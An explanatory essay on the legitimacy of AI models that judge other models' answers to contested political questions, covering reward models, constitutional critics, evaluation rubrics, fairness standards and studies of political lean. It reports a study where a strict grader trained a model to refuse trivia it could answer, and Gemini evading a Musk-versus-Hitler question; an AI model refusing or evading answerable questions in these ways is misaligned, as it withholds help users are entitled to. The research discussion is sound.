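# The legitimacy of AI systems that judge other AI systems on contested political matters

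## What is an AI judge, and what would make its verdicts legitimate?

An AI judge is a model that scores, filters or criticises the output of another model. Most AI judges are now large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and engineers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use AI judges during training, in testing, and after release to check live conversations. A verdict is the judge's decision about one output or a pair of outputs.

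Anyone with the right answer can check an AI judge's verdict on a sum or a piece of code, but nobody can check its verdicts on many political questions this way. Matters such as abortion and immigration are contested, meaning that large groups disagree about the values at stake, the facts, or what a fair answer would look like. A model that grades answers to such questions influences what millions of people read, and those who dislike the result may ask who gave it the authority to judge. Political theorists have long asked the same about courts and governments, and they call this a question of legitimacy.

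An AI judge's verdict takes one of two forms, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses as functions. In scoring, the judge receives an instruction *I*, a question *Q* and one response *R*, and returns a score, y = LLM(I, Q, R). In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and returns a preference, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Any standard of fairness the judge applies has to come either from *I*, which the developer writes, or from the judge's training, which is much harder to inspect.

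### One answer, four judges

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal after the twelfth week of pregnancy. The draft answer gives the case for a woman's control over her own body, then the case for protecting the fetus, and closes by saying that each country's legislature should set the limit. That conclusion sounds moderate, but it will annoy people who think the question shouldn't be left to a majority, whether because they see abortion as a right or because they see it as killing.

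In training, a reward model takes the question and the draft answer and outputs a number. Training software then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Users never see the number, and the developer's staff are more likely to look at averages than at single scores. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version for factual questions, in which a judge compares the response with a known correct answer and prints a letter. An "A" earns a reward of 1, and any other letter earns 0. The abortion question has no correct answer to compare the response with.

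A judge's verdicts during training can change how a model answers questions the judge never graded. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that one of the models already answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, on questions it had not trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. To find the cause, Yue and Vance took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key would, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve capitals by hand. Refusals rose from 5% to 90%. When the researchers blocked the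 words "I don't know", the model named most of the capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them. Neither its overall accuracy nor its overall rate of abstention revealed the problem.

The percentages come from tests on capitals, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they do not apply to a political question like abortion, though the mechanism may well transfer. A judge that is slightly less confident in one kind of answer, such as those that take a religious argument seriously, could produce a chatbot that avoids all such answers, and the usual summary figures might not reveal it.

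The constitutional critic also works in training, but from a written list of principles. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the method in 2022 as "Constitutional AI". In its original form, a model wrote an answer, criticised it against one principle from the list and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its preferences supplied the reward for training. Given a principle against taking political sides, the critic might criticise the abortion answer for endorsing legislatures over courts and recommend removing the last sentence. Only the training system uses this criticism, which changes the text the next model learns from.

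The details of that procedure are now out of date. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons. *Claude's new constitution*, the post that announced the change, says that Claude uses the document to write training conversations, to produce responses in line with its values and to rank possible responses. The post does not mention the old cycle of criticism and revision, and says that the approach has "evolved significantly", so the constitutional critic now seems to rank responses more than it edits them. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put the document at 20,000 words and discuss its role in both supervised learning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores). Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped to write the document, said in a talk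 at Yale Law School, speaking for himself, that creating and grading training data is a more important use of it than giving the model instructions.

Once the chatbot is ready for testing, a judge receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score, often with reasons. In one set-up tested in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the judge rates two answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then names a winner or declares a tie. Under a political rubric, the abortion answer might lose a point for recommending who should decide. The developer's evaluation team sees this verdict, and the public may see an average if the company publishes one. The verdict bears on whether the company retrains the model, releases it or advertises it as fair, but it doesn't change the answer itself.

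A classifier acts last, when a real user asks the question. It reads the question, the draft answer or both, and labels what it reads as allowed or disallowed. The user may then see a refusal or a stock message, often without a reason. Each label affects one conversation, but the same filter runs on every other conversation too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how large platforms filter abusive posts, with small, fast models reading everything and larger language models handling grey areas such as sarcasm. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that strong benchmark results did not carry over evenly when models had to apply one criterion at a time, so a filter with good average scores could still block too much or too little.

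Some of that trouble is strictness, a readiness to find fault regardless of political side. Kath and colleagues report work in which older chat models, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much text as abusive, while another family of models labelled too little. A strict filter may block answers about abortion from every camp, whereas a politically biased one treats comparable answers from different camps differently. A high overall refusal rate is consistent with either fault.

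### Why developers hand the work to models

The practical case for AI judges rests on volume, cost and consistency. Soumik calls human evaluation the gold standard but says it is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. In his April 2026 comparison of judging methods, a verdict cost between about $0.001 and $0.015, depending on the model, or about $1,000 to $15,000 per million verdicts. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores during training, faster than any team of human readers could produce them. Large models can also be too slow and expensive, so Kath and colleagues reserve them for difficult posts.

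A judge model's consistency can also spread a bias across all its verdicts. The best configuration in Soumik's tests agreed with human preferences on 71% of 400 comparisons. Soumik also showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, and four of the five judge models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Those models are no longer the newest, and a preference for bullet points does little harm. But the preferences of a human workforce vary and partly cancel out, whereas a single judge model applies the same preferences, including any political ones, to every answer it scores.

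Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that language models in content moderation work through "rules by the millions", vast networks of tiny rules that nobody wrote down. They also argue that the adoption of these models has outpaced people's capacity to monitor them.

### Accurate, rightful, accepted

A verdict is accurate if it applies the judge's rule correctly or matches the right answer where one exists. Separately, the judge has normative legitimacy if it has a good claim to decide, and perceived legitimacy if people, including those who lose, actually accept its authority.

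*Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) describes a case in which moderators applied a rule accurately, but the rule was not a legitimate basis for the decision. Facebook removed a comment in which one user called another a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions for Facebook's parent company Meta, found that the removal followed the platform's community standards. It still overturned the removal because it conflicted with Facebook's own stated values and with international human rights law.

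People can also accept a decision they doubt. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that when the US Supreme Court decided the disputed 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, people complied quickly and the court's standing did not measurably fall. Many of those who complied thought the ruling was wrong. An AI judge without comparable goodwill could give a better-reasoned verdict and still have it rejected outright.

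Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, has given the best-known account of where such goodwill comes from, under the name of procedural justice. People accept decisions, even unwelcome ones, more readily when they have a voice (a chance to put their side), the decision-maker is neutral (applies the rules without favour), they are treated with respect, and they get an explanation they can follow.

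Tyler's research concerns people who know that someone is deciding about them, and most verdicts by AI judges involve no such person. When a reward model gives a view of abortion a low score, the people who hold that view took no part in the process and will never learn that it happened. A user blocked by a classifier at least sees a refusal, and a company could add a reason and a complaint button. For verdicts in training, a company can offer voice and explanation only about the rules or the judge's overall record.

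Pan and colleagues tested how process affects perceived legitimacy by showing 93 US Facebook users moderation decisions about posts that had divided an earlier group of participants. Each participant saw four decisions, attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users, with the outcome (removed or left up) assigned at random. On a legitimacy scale from 5 to 25, expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected the scores more than any difference between the processes. When asked to compare the four processes at the end, 51% of participants picked the algorithm as the most impartial, but only 30% picked it as the most trustworthy and 34% picked it as the least trustworthy. The sample was small, and the study appeared before ChatGPT, so participants were probably not picturing a system that can write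 out its reasons.

### Two proposals for judging the judges

Most studies of moderation by language models measure how often the model decides correctly, which usually means how often it agrees with human moderators. Huang's main argument is that this is the wrong thing to measure. Humans also disagree with one another. Of 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years, 26 drew dissents and seven split five to four. Overall accuracy also doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. A system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if the remaining errors fell mostly on one group. Huang gives racial minorities and LGBTQ people as examples, but the reasoning applies equally to religious conservatives or supporters of an opposition party.

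Huang separates easy cases from hard ones. In easy cases, such as spam, a moderator should be accurate, fast and transparent. A case is hard when the facts or context are unclear, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. In hard cases, Huang wants moderators to give reasons for their decisions and let users participate, including through a right to comment and appeal. On this view, language models contribute more by sorting hard cases from easy ones, drafting explanations, gathering context for human reviewers and helping users take part than by being right more often.

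Huang holds that in hard cases, how a decision is made matters more than which side it favours. That is defensible as a claim about how power ought to work, but it fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' result as a prediction about what losers will accept, because they found that the outcome mattered more than the process. Sorting questions into easy and hard is also a problem. Whether a question is settled is often what the political dispute is about, as with the effect of immigration on wages, so classifying such a question as easy already means taking a position. Huang concedes that the line is hard to draw.

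In the law article *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (July 2026), Abiri moves further from performance as a basis for legitimacy. He treats legitimacy as recognition, meaning that people subject to a power believe it is exercised rightfully. Alignment research studies whether a system pursues the right objectives, while legitimacy, for Abiri, concerns what gives anyone the right to set them. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a full legitimacy crisis. His precedent is social media, where platforms let far more people publish, but the public still came to question why a few firms should set the rules of speech.

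Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means that rules for consequential systems should come from sources a political community already treats as authoritative, such as legislatures, regulators or recognised professional bodies. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that local people know how to use, so that they can foresee outcomes. Contestation means a credible second look at decisions. Abiri's practical test for contestation is whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and then receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in terms the institution has publicly declared.

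A classifier could pass this test if its operator built an appeal route with an independent reviewer. A reward model fails it because the people affected cannot see that there is anything to challenge. Where giving reasons for each decision is not feasible, Abiri allows institutions to publish stable principles for the system as a whole and let people contest those instead.

Claude's constitution partly meets the standard because it is public and gives reasons. But Carlsmith acknowledges that very few people write such documents, and that readers often can't predict from the text what Claude will do, because the model is meant to weigh considerations and use judgment. He would look to elected governments for democratic input before focus groups or experts, but adds that American democracy alone would not be enough, since the people affected live all over the world. Abiri also doubts that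 any single global settlement would win recognition across countries. A limit on how AI answers questions about abortion may seem obvious in Sweden but look like foreign interference in Poland or Nigeria.

Abiri's article offers theory and a reading of other people's studies rather than new data. Its definition of legitimacy as belief carries a risk, because a company might produce that belief through ceremony. Abiri cites survey research in China in which legal forms, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy of even controversial policies such as online censorship. He warns of "legitimacy-washing" and insists that appeals must sometimes change outcomes. That requirement reintroduces a normative standard, which the account needs.

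### No answer key

Judging is close to a solved problem when the judge has an answer key. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model given the correct answer agreed with human graders on 98.0% of factual questions with a single answer and 99.3% of those with several. A person who loses such a verdict can check it by redoing the sum, running the code or looking up the date, and if the judge was wrong, can prove it even to people who dislike them.

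The abortion answer allows no such proof. Two readers may agree on every medical and legal fact in it and still disagree about whether it is fair, because "fair" has several reasonable meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a model settles on one meaning of such a word. The paper accepts that models must often do this to be useful, but warns that the choice moves from people who have to defend it in public to the companies that design and deploy the model, which it calls "displacement of interpretive authority". A related risk, "normative smuggling", arises when the model's own criteria replace the user's and the result looks neutral. Human institutions also fix the meanings of words, but usually through known procedures and under someone's name, so opponents can appeal or respond.

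Carlsmith is less concerned about undefined words. He argues that models understand ordinary usage and that writers of constitutions need not settle every boundary, since the stakes usually shrink as a case approaches the edge of a concept. This is plausible for honesty, where it matters little whether a mild exaggeration counts as a lie. On contested matters, however, the stakes often grow near the boundary, because the parties are fighting over where it lies. For example, whether "leave it to the legislature" is a neutral remark or a substantive position on abortion is a borderline question, but for both camps it is nearly the whole dispute.

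More capable judges will not remove the difficulty. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how judge models weigh different qualities of an answer, states that better perception "does not specify whose standards a judge should follow". A stronger model may detect every slanted adjective in the abortion answer, but someone still has to tell it how much a slanted adjective matters compared with a missing argument. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights will give it different instructions.

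## What counts as a fair answer to a contested political question?

Researchers and developers have proposed at least five standards for judging whether a political answer is fair, and one answer can pass some and fail others. The earlier abortion answer, which sets out both cases and leaves the limit to each country's legislature, passes if the judge only checks for arguments from both sides. It may fail if the test is how readers on each side react to it. If the test is equal treatment of opposing requests, the judge needs a second answer to compare before it can decide.

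### Equal treatment of mirror-image requests

Even-handedness means answering mirror-image requests from opposing sides with equal depth, engagement and quality. If one user wants an essay defending a twelve-week abortion limit and another wants an essay attacking it, the model should write two good essays or decline both. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar standard "uniform neutrality", under which a model that expresses a sentiment about Trump should express a similar one about Obama. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly allows a model to match the user's tone, but holds that its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the slant of the question.

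This standard is attractive because the judge needs no view about abortion and only has to compare two pieces of writing. It also works for persuasive essays, where the user has asked for one side and a balanced text would fail the task. But a classifier that reads one live conversation at a time cannot apply it.

It is hard to write political questions that truly mirror each other. OpenAI's test set has about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic from different political perspectives. On the border, the charged liberal version asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative version says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the government doesn't use the military. One user wants the reasons for an existing policy and the other wants to know why the government hasn't adopted a new one, so two excellent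 answers could differ in length and content without bias. If only one of two requests rests on a false premise, engaging equally with both is a fault. A model can also get a perfect score on a test that only compares paired answers by treating both sides equally badly.

### Both sides' arguments in every answer

A judge can check a single answer for the main arguments on each side. Fisher and colleagues call this standard "reasonable pluralism", after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people in a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable views. At its best, the standard gives every user the opposing case, including those who would never have looked for it.

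Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but a judge has to define it precisely. Fisher and colleagues tested four models on 48 statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead offered several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o came closest overall to the behaviour the researchers wanted, but it had also labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with human checks on a small sample only 75% of the time.

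In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots by this standard, using questions researchers designed, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The right-wing platform Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles".

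Part of Gemini's score came from a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The coding rewards this as balance, though it is doubtful that most Republicans would see that position as their own.

The format of the test greatly affected its results. The Post's instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and called it an "essay". A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 with the same instructions got a similar figure. Without the 30-word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62%, and without any of the instructions it fell to 34%. The critic then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one, and the share fell to 15.8%. Claude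 Opus 4.8 went from 38% under the Post's instructions to 9.3% without them, and to zero on the narrower set.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, coded the replication, and each was made by the same company as one of the tested models. The critic checked only small samples by hand. Still, Sol agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels, so differences in coding explain little of the gap. Most of it comes from the instructions and the choice of questions.

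The lean persists in the replication. Under stricter coding, which also counted a stated preference or a token treatment of the right, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers on the narrower set tilted left to some degree, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. About a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers gave right-leaning arguments no substantive treatment. A judge that only counts the sides an answer presents would miss most of this. The 30-word answers also provide some information, because they show which argument a model keeps when it has room for only one.

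### A central position on a political scale

Many studies give a model a political questionnaire and place its answers on a left–right scale. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and they let anyone compare a model with parties or voters. The middle of the scale is an obvious definition of fairness, but whoever writes the questionnaire decides where the middle is. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado warns that political-orientation tests "inevitably exhibit their own calibration biases".

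*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models and respondents from a large US election survey on one scale, built from 46 questions. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3, so zero was not halfway between them. The scale accounted for 32% of the variation in answers, so it missed most of what people disagreed about. Every model landed on the Democratic side of the voters' scale, but models looked more moderate when compared with legislators and judges. Choosing which of these groups should define the centre is a political decision.

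A model's apparent political lean also depends on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about political principles, with their positions on referendum proposals. The models looked left-wing on the principles and centre-right on the referendums. One explanation in the paper is that some models reject more proposals when the costs are explicit. Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than their opponents, so general caution about change looks like a move to the right. Grok and Mistral rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates, which looks more like general strictness than a political lean.

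Most questionnaires also force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that this format rules out a balanced answer. The model in that study gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 open prompts, although forced-choice studies usually find a left lean. A model can also average out at the centre by taking far-left positions on some questions and far-right positions on others. Even an accurately measured centre reflects the views of moderates, which Fisher and colleagues note are a political position like any other.

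### Slant as readers perceive it

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Stanford's Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide what counted as a fair answer. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Readers compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer told Fox Business that readers said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and in which direction (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*). *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans.

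On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant and found it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats found it in those of seven. Readers saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On a scale where zero means no slant and negative numbers favour Democrats, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers saw no slant on 21 topics.

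The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. Readers also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the models. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model's ordinary answer had called for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both positions and said that states remain divided.

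In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round covering models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers they saw as unslanted, so the demand for neutrality does not come only from the right. Readers ranked Grok as the most left-leaning model, yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, according to eWeek's article *Anthropic*. The two results are compatible, because a model can write equally good essays for both camps on request and still lean one way when someone asks an open question.

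Perceived slant fits perceived legitimacy closely because it measures the reactions of the people whose acceptance matters. But it also reflects their mistakes. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as hostile to their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Hall acknowledges that what users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that neutral answers may favour the status quo. Large surveys are also expensive, and Hall found that models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's, so an AI judge with this standard in its rubric may not measure what readers see.

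### Maximum equal approval

An answer can seem unslanted to readers and still be useless, as refusals often are. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a rule that also rewards quality. He defines a neutral answer as one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. He compares this definition to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

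Stray rejects the simpler rule that AI should never change anyone's political opinions. Developers could train a model to follow this rule by penalising every shift in users' voting intentions. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the model would learn to hide those reasons or even lie about them.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the rule a formal statement. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing sides give to answer y to question x. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The rule selects the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap:

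y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose 70% of the left and 40% of the right approve of answer A, and 55% of each side approve of answer B. Both answers average 55%, so a judge that maximised average approval could choose either. Both are on the frontier, because switching from one to the other always lowers one side's approval. The gap between the sides is 30 points for A and zero for B, so the rule selects B. Comparing the ratio of the two sides' scores, or the score on the less satisfied side, also selects B.

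If 70% of users were on the left, A would please 61% of all users and B only 55%, and a majority vote would favour A. Stray's rule would still select B because it gives the two sides equal weight whatever their size. In this respect it is related to bridging, which counts approval only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree.

The frontier keeps the rule from rewarding equal dissatisfaction. An answer that 30% of each side approve of is perfectly balanced, but B eliminates it because B has higher approval on both sides. An answer with 60% approval on the left and 58% on the right would eliminate B as well, despite B's small gap. However, the rule can sacrifice a lot of approval on one side to make the two sides more equal. It would choose an answer with 61% approval on both sides over one with 80% on the left and 60% on the right, even though this lowers approval on the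 left by 19 points and raises it on the right by only one.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. They sorted participants by their position on each issue, not by party. Each participant rated four answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. Five models supplied their default answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

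On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The rule selected the balanced answer on 60% of issues and the runner-up on 15%. The balanced answer averaged 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side, while GPT's default answer averaged 0.60 and 0.72. Grok's default answers show why the rule needs both parts. They scored almost the same with both sides, 0.60 and 0.61, but reached the frontier on only 5% of issues because other answers usually scored higher with both sides.

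Balance lowered approval by less than 10% on average, compared with an answer that took the reader's side. Among conservatives, the drop on abortion was 26%, which Stray and colleagues attribute to readers who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". When participants rated whether an answer was fair, balance lowered ratings by 2% or less, so people will apparently call an answer fair while liking it less. A judge trained to predict approval could therefore rank the same answers differently from one trained to predict fairness.

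The formula does not measure truth. Suppose a large part of one side believes something false. An accurate answer wins 75% approval from the informed side and 30% from the other, while a vague answer that calls the matter open wins 50% from each. The rule selects the vague one. Stray and colleagues expect informed readers to disapprove of such evasions, and they hope that better answers exist, such as one that states the fact plainly but takes the doubters' worries seriously. If that answer won 60% and 52%, it would beat the vague one on both sides and the rule would select it. It is still unclear whether such answers can usually be found, and the experiment could not settle this because all 20 issues were disputes about values.

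The rule also depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest grouping the public by its actual opinions, so that if an answer has room for four positions, any quarter of the population that shares a view has its position included. Positions are included because people hold them, whatever their merits, except in cases such as incitement to violence. Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities gain from a rule that ignores group size, that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that opponents often dispute which of them holds the power.

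### The dispute over truth and balance

All five standards treat a consistent lean as at least a warning sign. Hagendorff (2025) disputes this in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that a model that is both harmless and honest, as developers intend, must lean left. On his account, harmlessness in practice means policies against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which match progressive values. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which puts models at odds with claims such as climate denial that are more common on the far right. He concludes that researchers who call the resulting lean a bias are in effect arguing against alignment.

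Some evidence fits the honesty half of the argument. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that reward models they trained on several popular datasets of true and false statements tended to develop a left lean. Hagendorff takes this as a sign that truth itself has a political leaning. Fulay and colleagues more cautiously say that the results raise questions about the datasets. A set of true statements can lean politically if the ones selected correct one side's favourite errors more often than the other's.

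The harmlessness half of Hagendorff's argument does not show that a left-wing lean is unavoidable. Hagendorff concedes that current training goals leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. The lean then follows from the developers' choice of values, and a different choice would produce a different lean. He also cites research linking left-wing governments to better health and lower inequality, but people who rank liberty or tradition higher need not accept those measures as the test of good government. Stray and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 gave answers with a clear liberal lean by default, while the same trained model showed almost no lean when asked for balance. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that training makes the lean unavoidable, at least on questions of value.

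Fisher and colleagues agree with Hagendorff that full neutrality is impossible, but they draw the opposite practical conclusion, that AI systems should try to approximate it. They argue that every answer takes some position, that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Training data also carry human biases, and because a model's outputs are partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a given conversation. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it.

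When asked a contested question, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the direct question, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish its leanings. A market can also offer models with different politics. Each option has drawbacks. A refusal favours nobody but could leave members of a minority ignorant of their rights, and a system that mirrors its users may reinforce what they already believe.

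A judge cannot score how close a model comes to neutrality until someone chooses which of these methods to measure it against, because some of them conflict. Treating all users alike, for example, is the opposite of mirroring each user's politics. Fisher and colleagues also record an objection to their claim that neutrality is impossible. Some philosophers ask only that the justification for a political principle not assume that one way of life is superior. People who already accept tolerance as a value may be able to achieve this narrower neutrality.

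Hall proposes different standards for different questions. Where evidence is mixed or values conflict, a model should set out the main perspectives. Where the evidence is overwhelming, it should state the conclusion. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that case. Most real disputes are less clear-cut, and for those Hall's distinction has the same difficulty as Huang's division into easy and hard cases. Stray and colleagues observe that disagreements about fact often depend on which sources and methods deserve trust.

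## Do AI judges lean to one political side?

A judge can apply any of these standards unevenly. Under a rubric that requires evidence from everyone, it might accept a claim about the benefits of immigration without a source but demand one for a claim about the costs. Researchers have found this unevenness in open reward models, which tended to score left-wing statements higher. They have also found that some judges are much stricter than others, and that judges react strongly to the name attached to a text. Far less research tests how current judges grade matched material from both sides, because most studies of AI and politics measure a model's own opinions.

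### Opinions and verdicts

A model's answers to a political questionnaire are weak evidence of how it would grade someone else's answer. Similarly, a teacher's politics don't determine whether they mark a conservative essay fairly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used Swiss referendums to show that a model's own opinions can shift with the type of question. Grading differs from answering a questionnaire even more than those types of question differ from each other.

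*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges whose politics had differed in the researchers' own experiments, with Grok-4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle. The three still gave similar scores to the same set of role-play answers. Kappa, which measures agreement between two judges beyond chance, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. A detailed rubric seems to have mattered more than the judges' own opinions. But judges can agree because they share a fault, so high agreement does not rule out a lean.

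### How to measure a lean

A judge leans if it makes more mistakes against one side than against the other on comparable material. Suppose each side submits 100 answers that deserve to pass. Judge A rejects 30 from each side, and Judge B rejects 5 from the left and 15 from the right. If *f*(L) and *f*(R) are the shares of good answers that a judge wrongly rejects from the left and the right, then

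lean = *f*(R) − *f*(L), and strictness = (*f*(L) + *f*(R)) / 2

Judge A has a strictness of 30% and no lean. Judge B has a strictness of only 10%, but it leans against the right by 10 percentage points. A full measurement would also count the bad answers from each side that a judge wrongly passes.

Contested political questions have no answer key, so researchers test AI judges with pairs of texts that should receive the same verdict. They may write opposing statements of equal quality, or take one text and change only the author's name or the country it describes. If a judge treats the two texts differently, it has made a mistake on at least one of them, even if nobody can say which. The method depends on how well the two texts match.

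A small gap between a lenient judge's rejection rates for left-wing and right-wing answers is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a judge's scores follow a bell curve and it marks every right-wing answer down by 0.2 standard deviations. If its pass mark is high enough to reject 50% of left-wing answers, it will reject 58% of right-wing ones. If the pass mark is low enough that only 2.3% of left-wing answers fail, 3.6% of right-wing ones will. The bias is the same in both cases, but the gap is eight percentage points in the first and just over one in the second.

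### Left, right and balanced texts

Khetan and Khetan tested their judges on three control answers, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. On a scale from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left), the left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges could evidently tell the sides apart, but they placed the balanced answer closer to the left-leaning control (35 points away) than to the right-leaning one (78 points away).

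Much of that asymmetry may come from the rubric. Instead of scoring "left" or "right" directly, the judges scored ten traits from 0 to 20. The researchers then subtracted 10 from each score, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. The rubric counts "nuanced pragmatism", the habit of balancing competing values, as left with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" as right with a weight of −1. Suppose a careful, balanced answer contains no left-wing opinions and scores 16 for nuance, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. Its total is 6 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1), or +11.25, which is left of center.

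In the benchmark's main result, seven of the eight tested models averaged between about +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. If a balanced text scores 15.5, roughly half of the left lean reported for the other seven could come from the scale. Khetan and Khetan write that the judges "strongly penalize right responses", but the score of −62.3 measures how right-wing the judges thought the answer was, not how good they thought it was. There was only one control answer of each kind, so the right-wing text may have been more extreme than the left-wing one.

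A rubric can measure political position separately from unfairness. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), several judges rate each answer's political position from −10 to +10 and separately flag four faults: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded wording, leaving out one side's arguments, and moralising beyond the evidence. An answer can therefore be left or right of centre without counting as biased.

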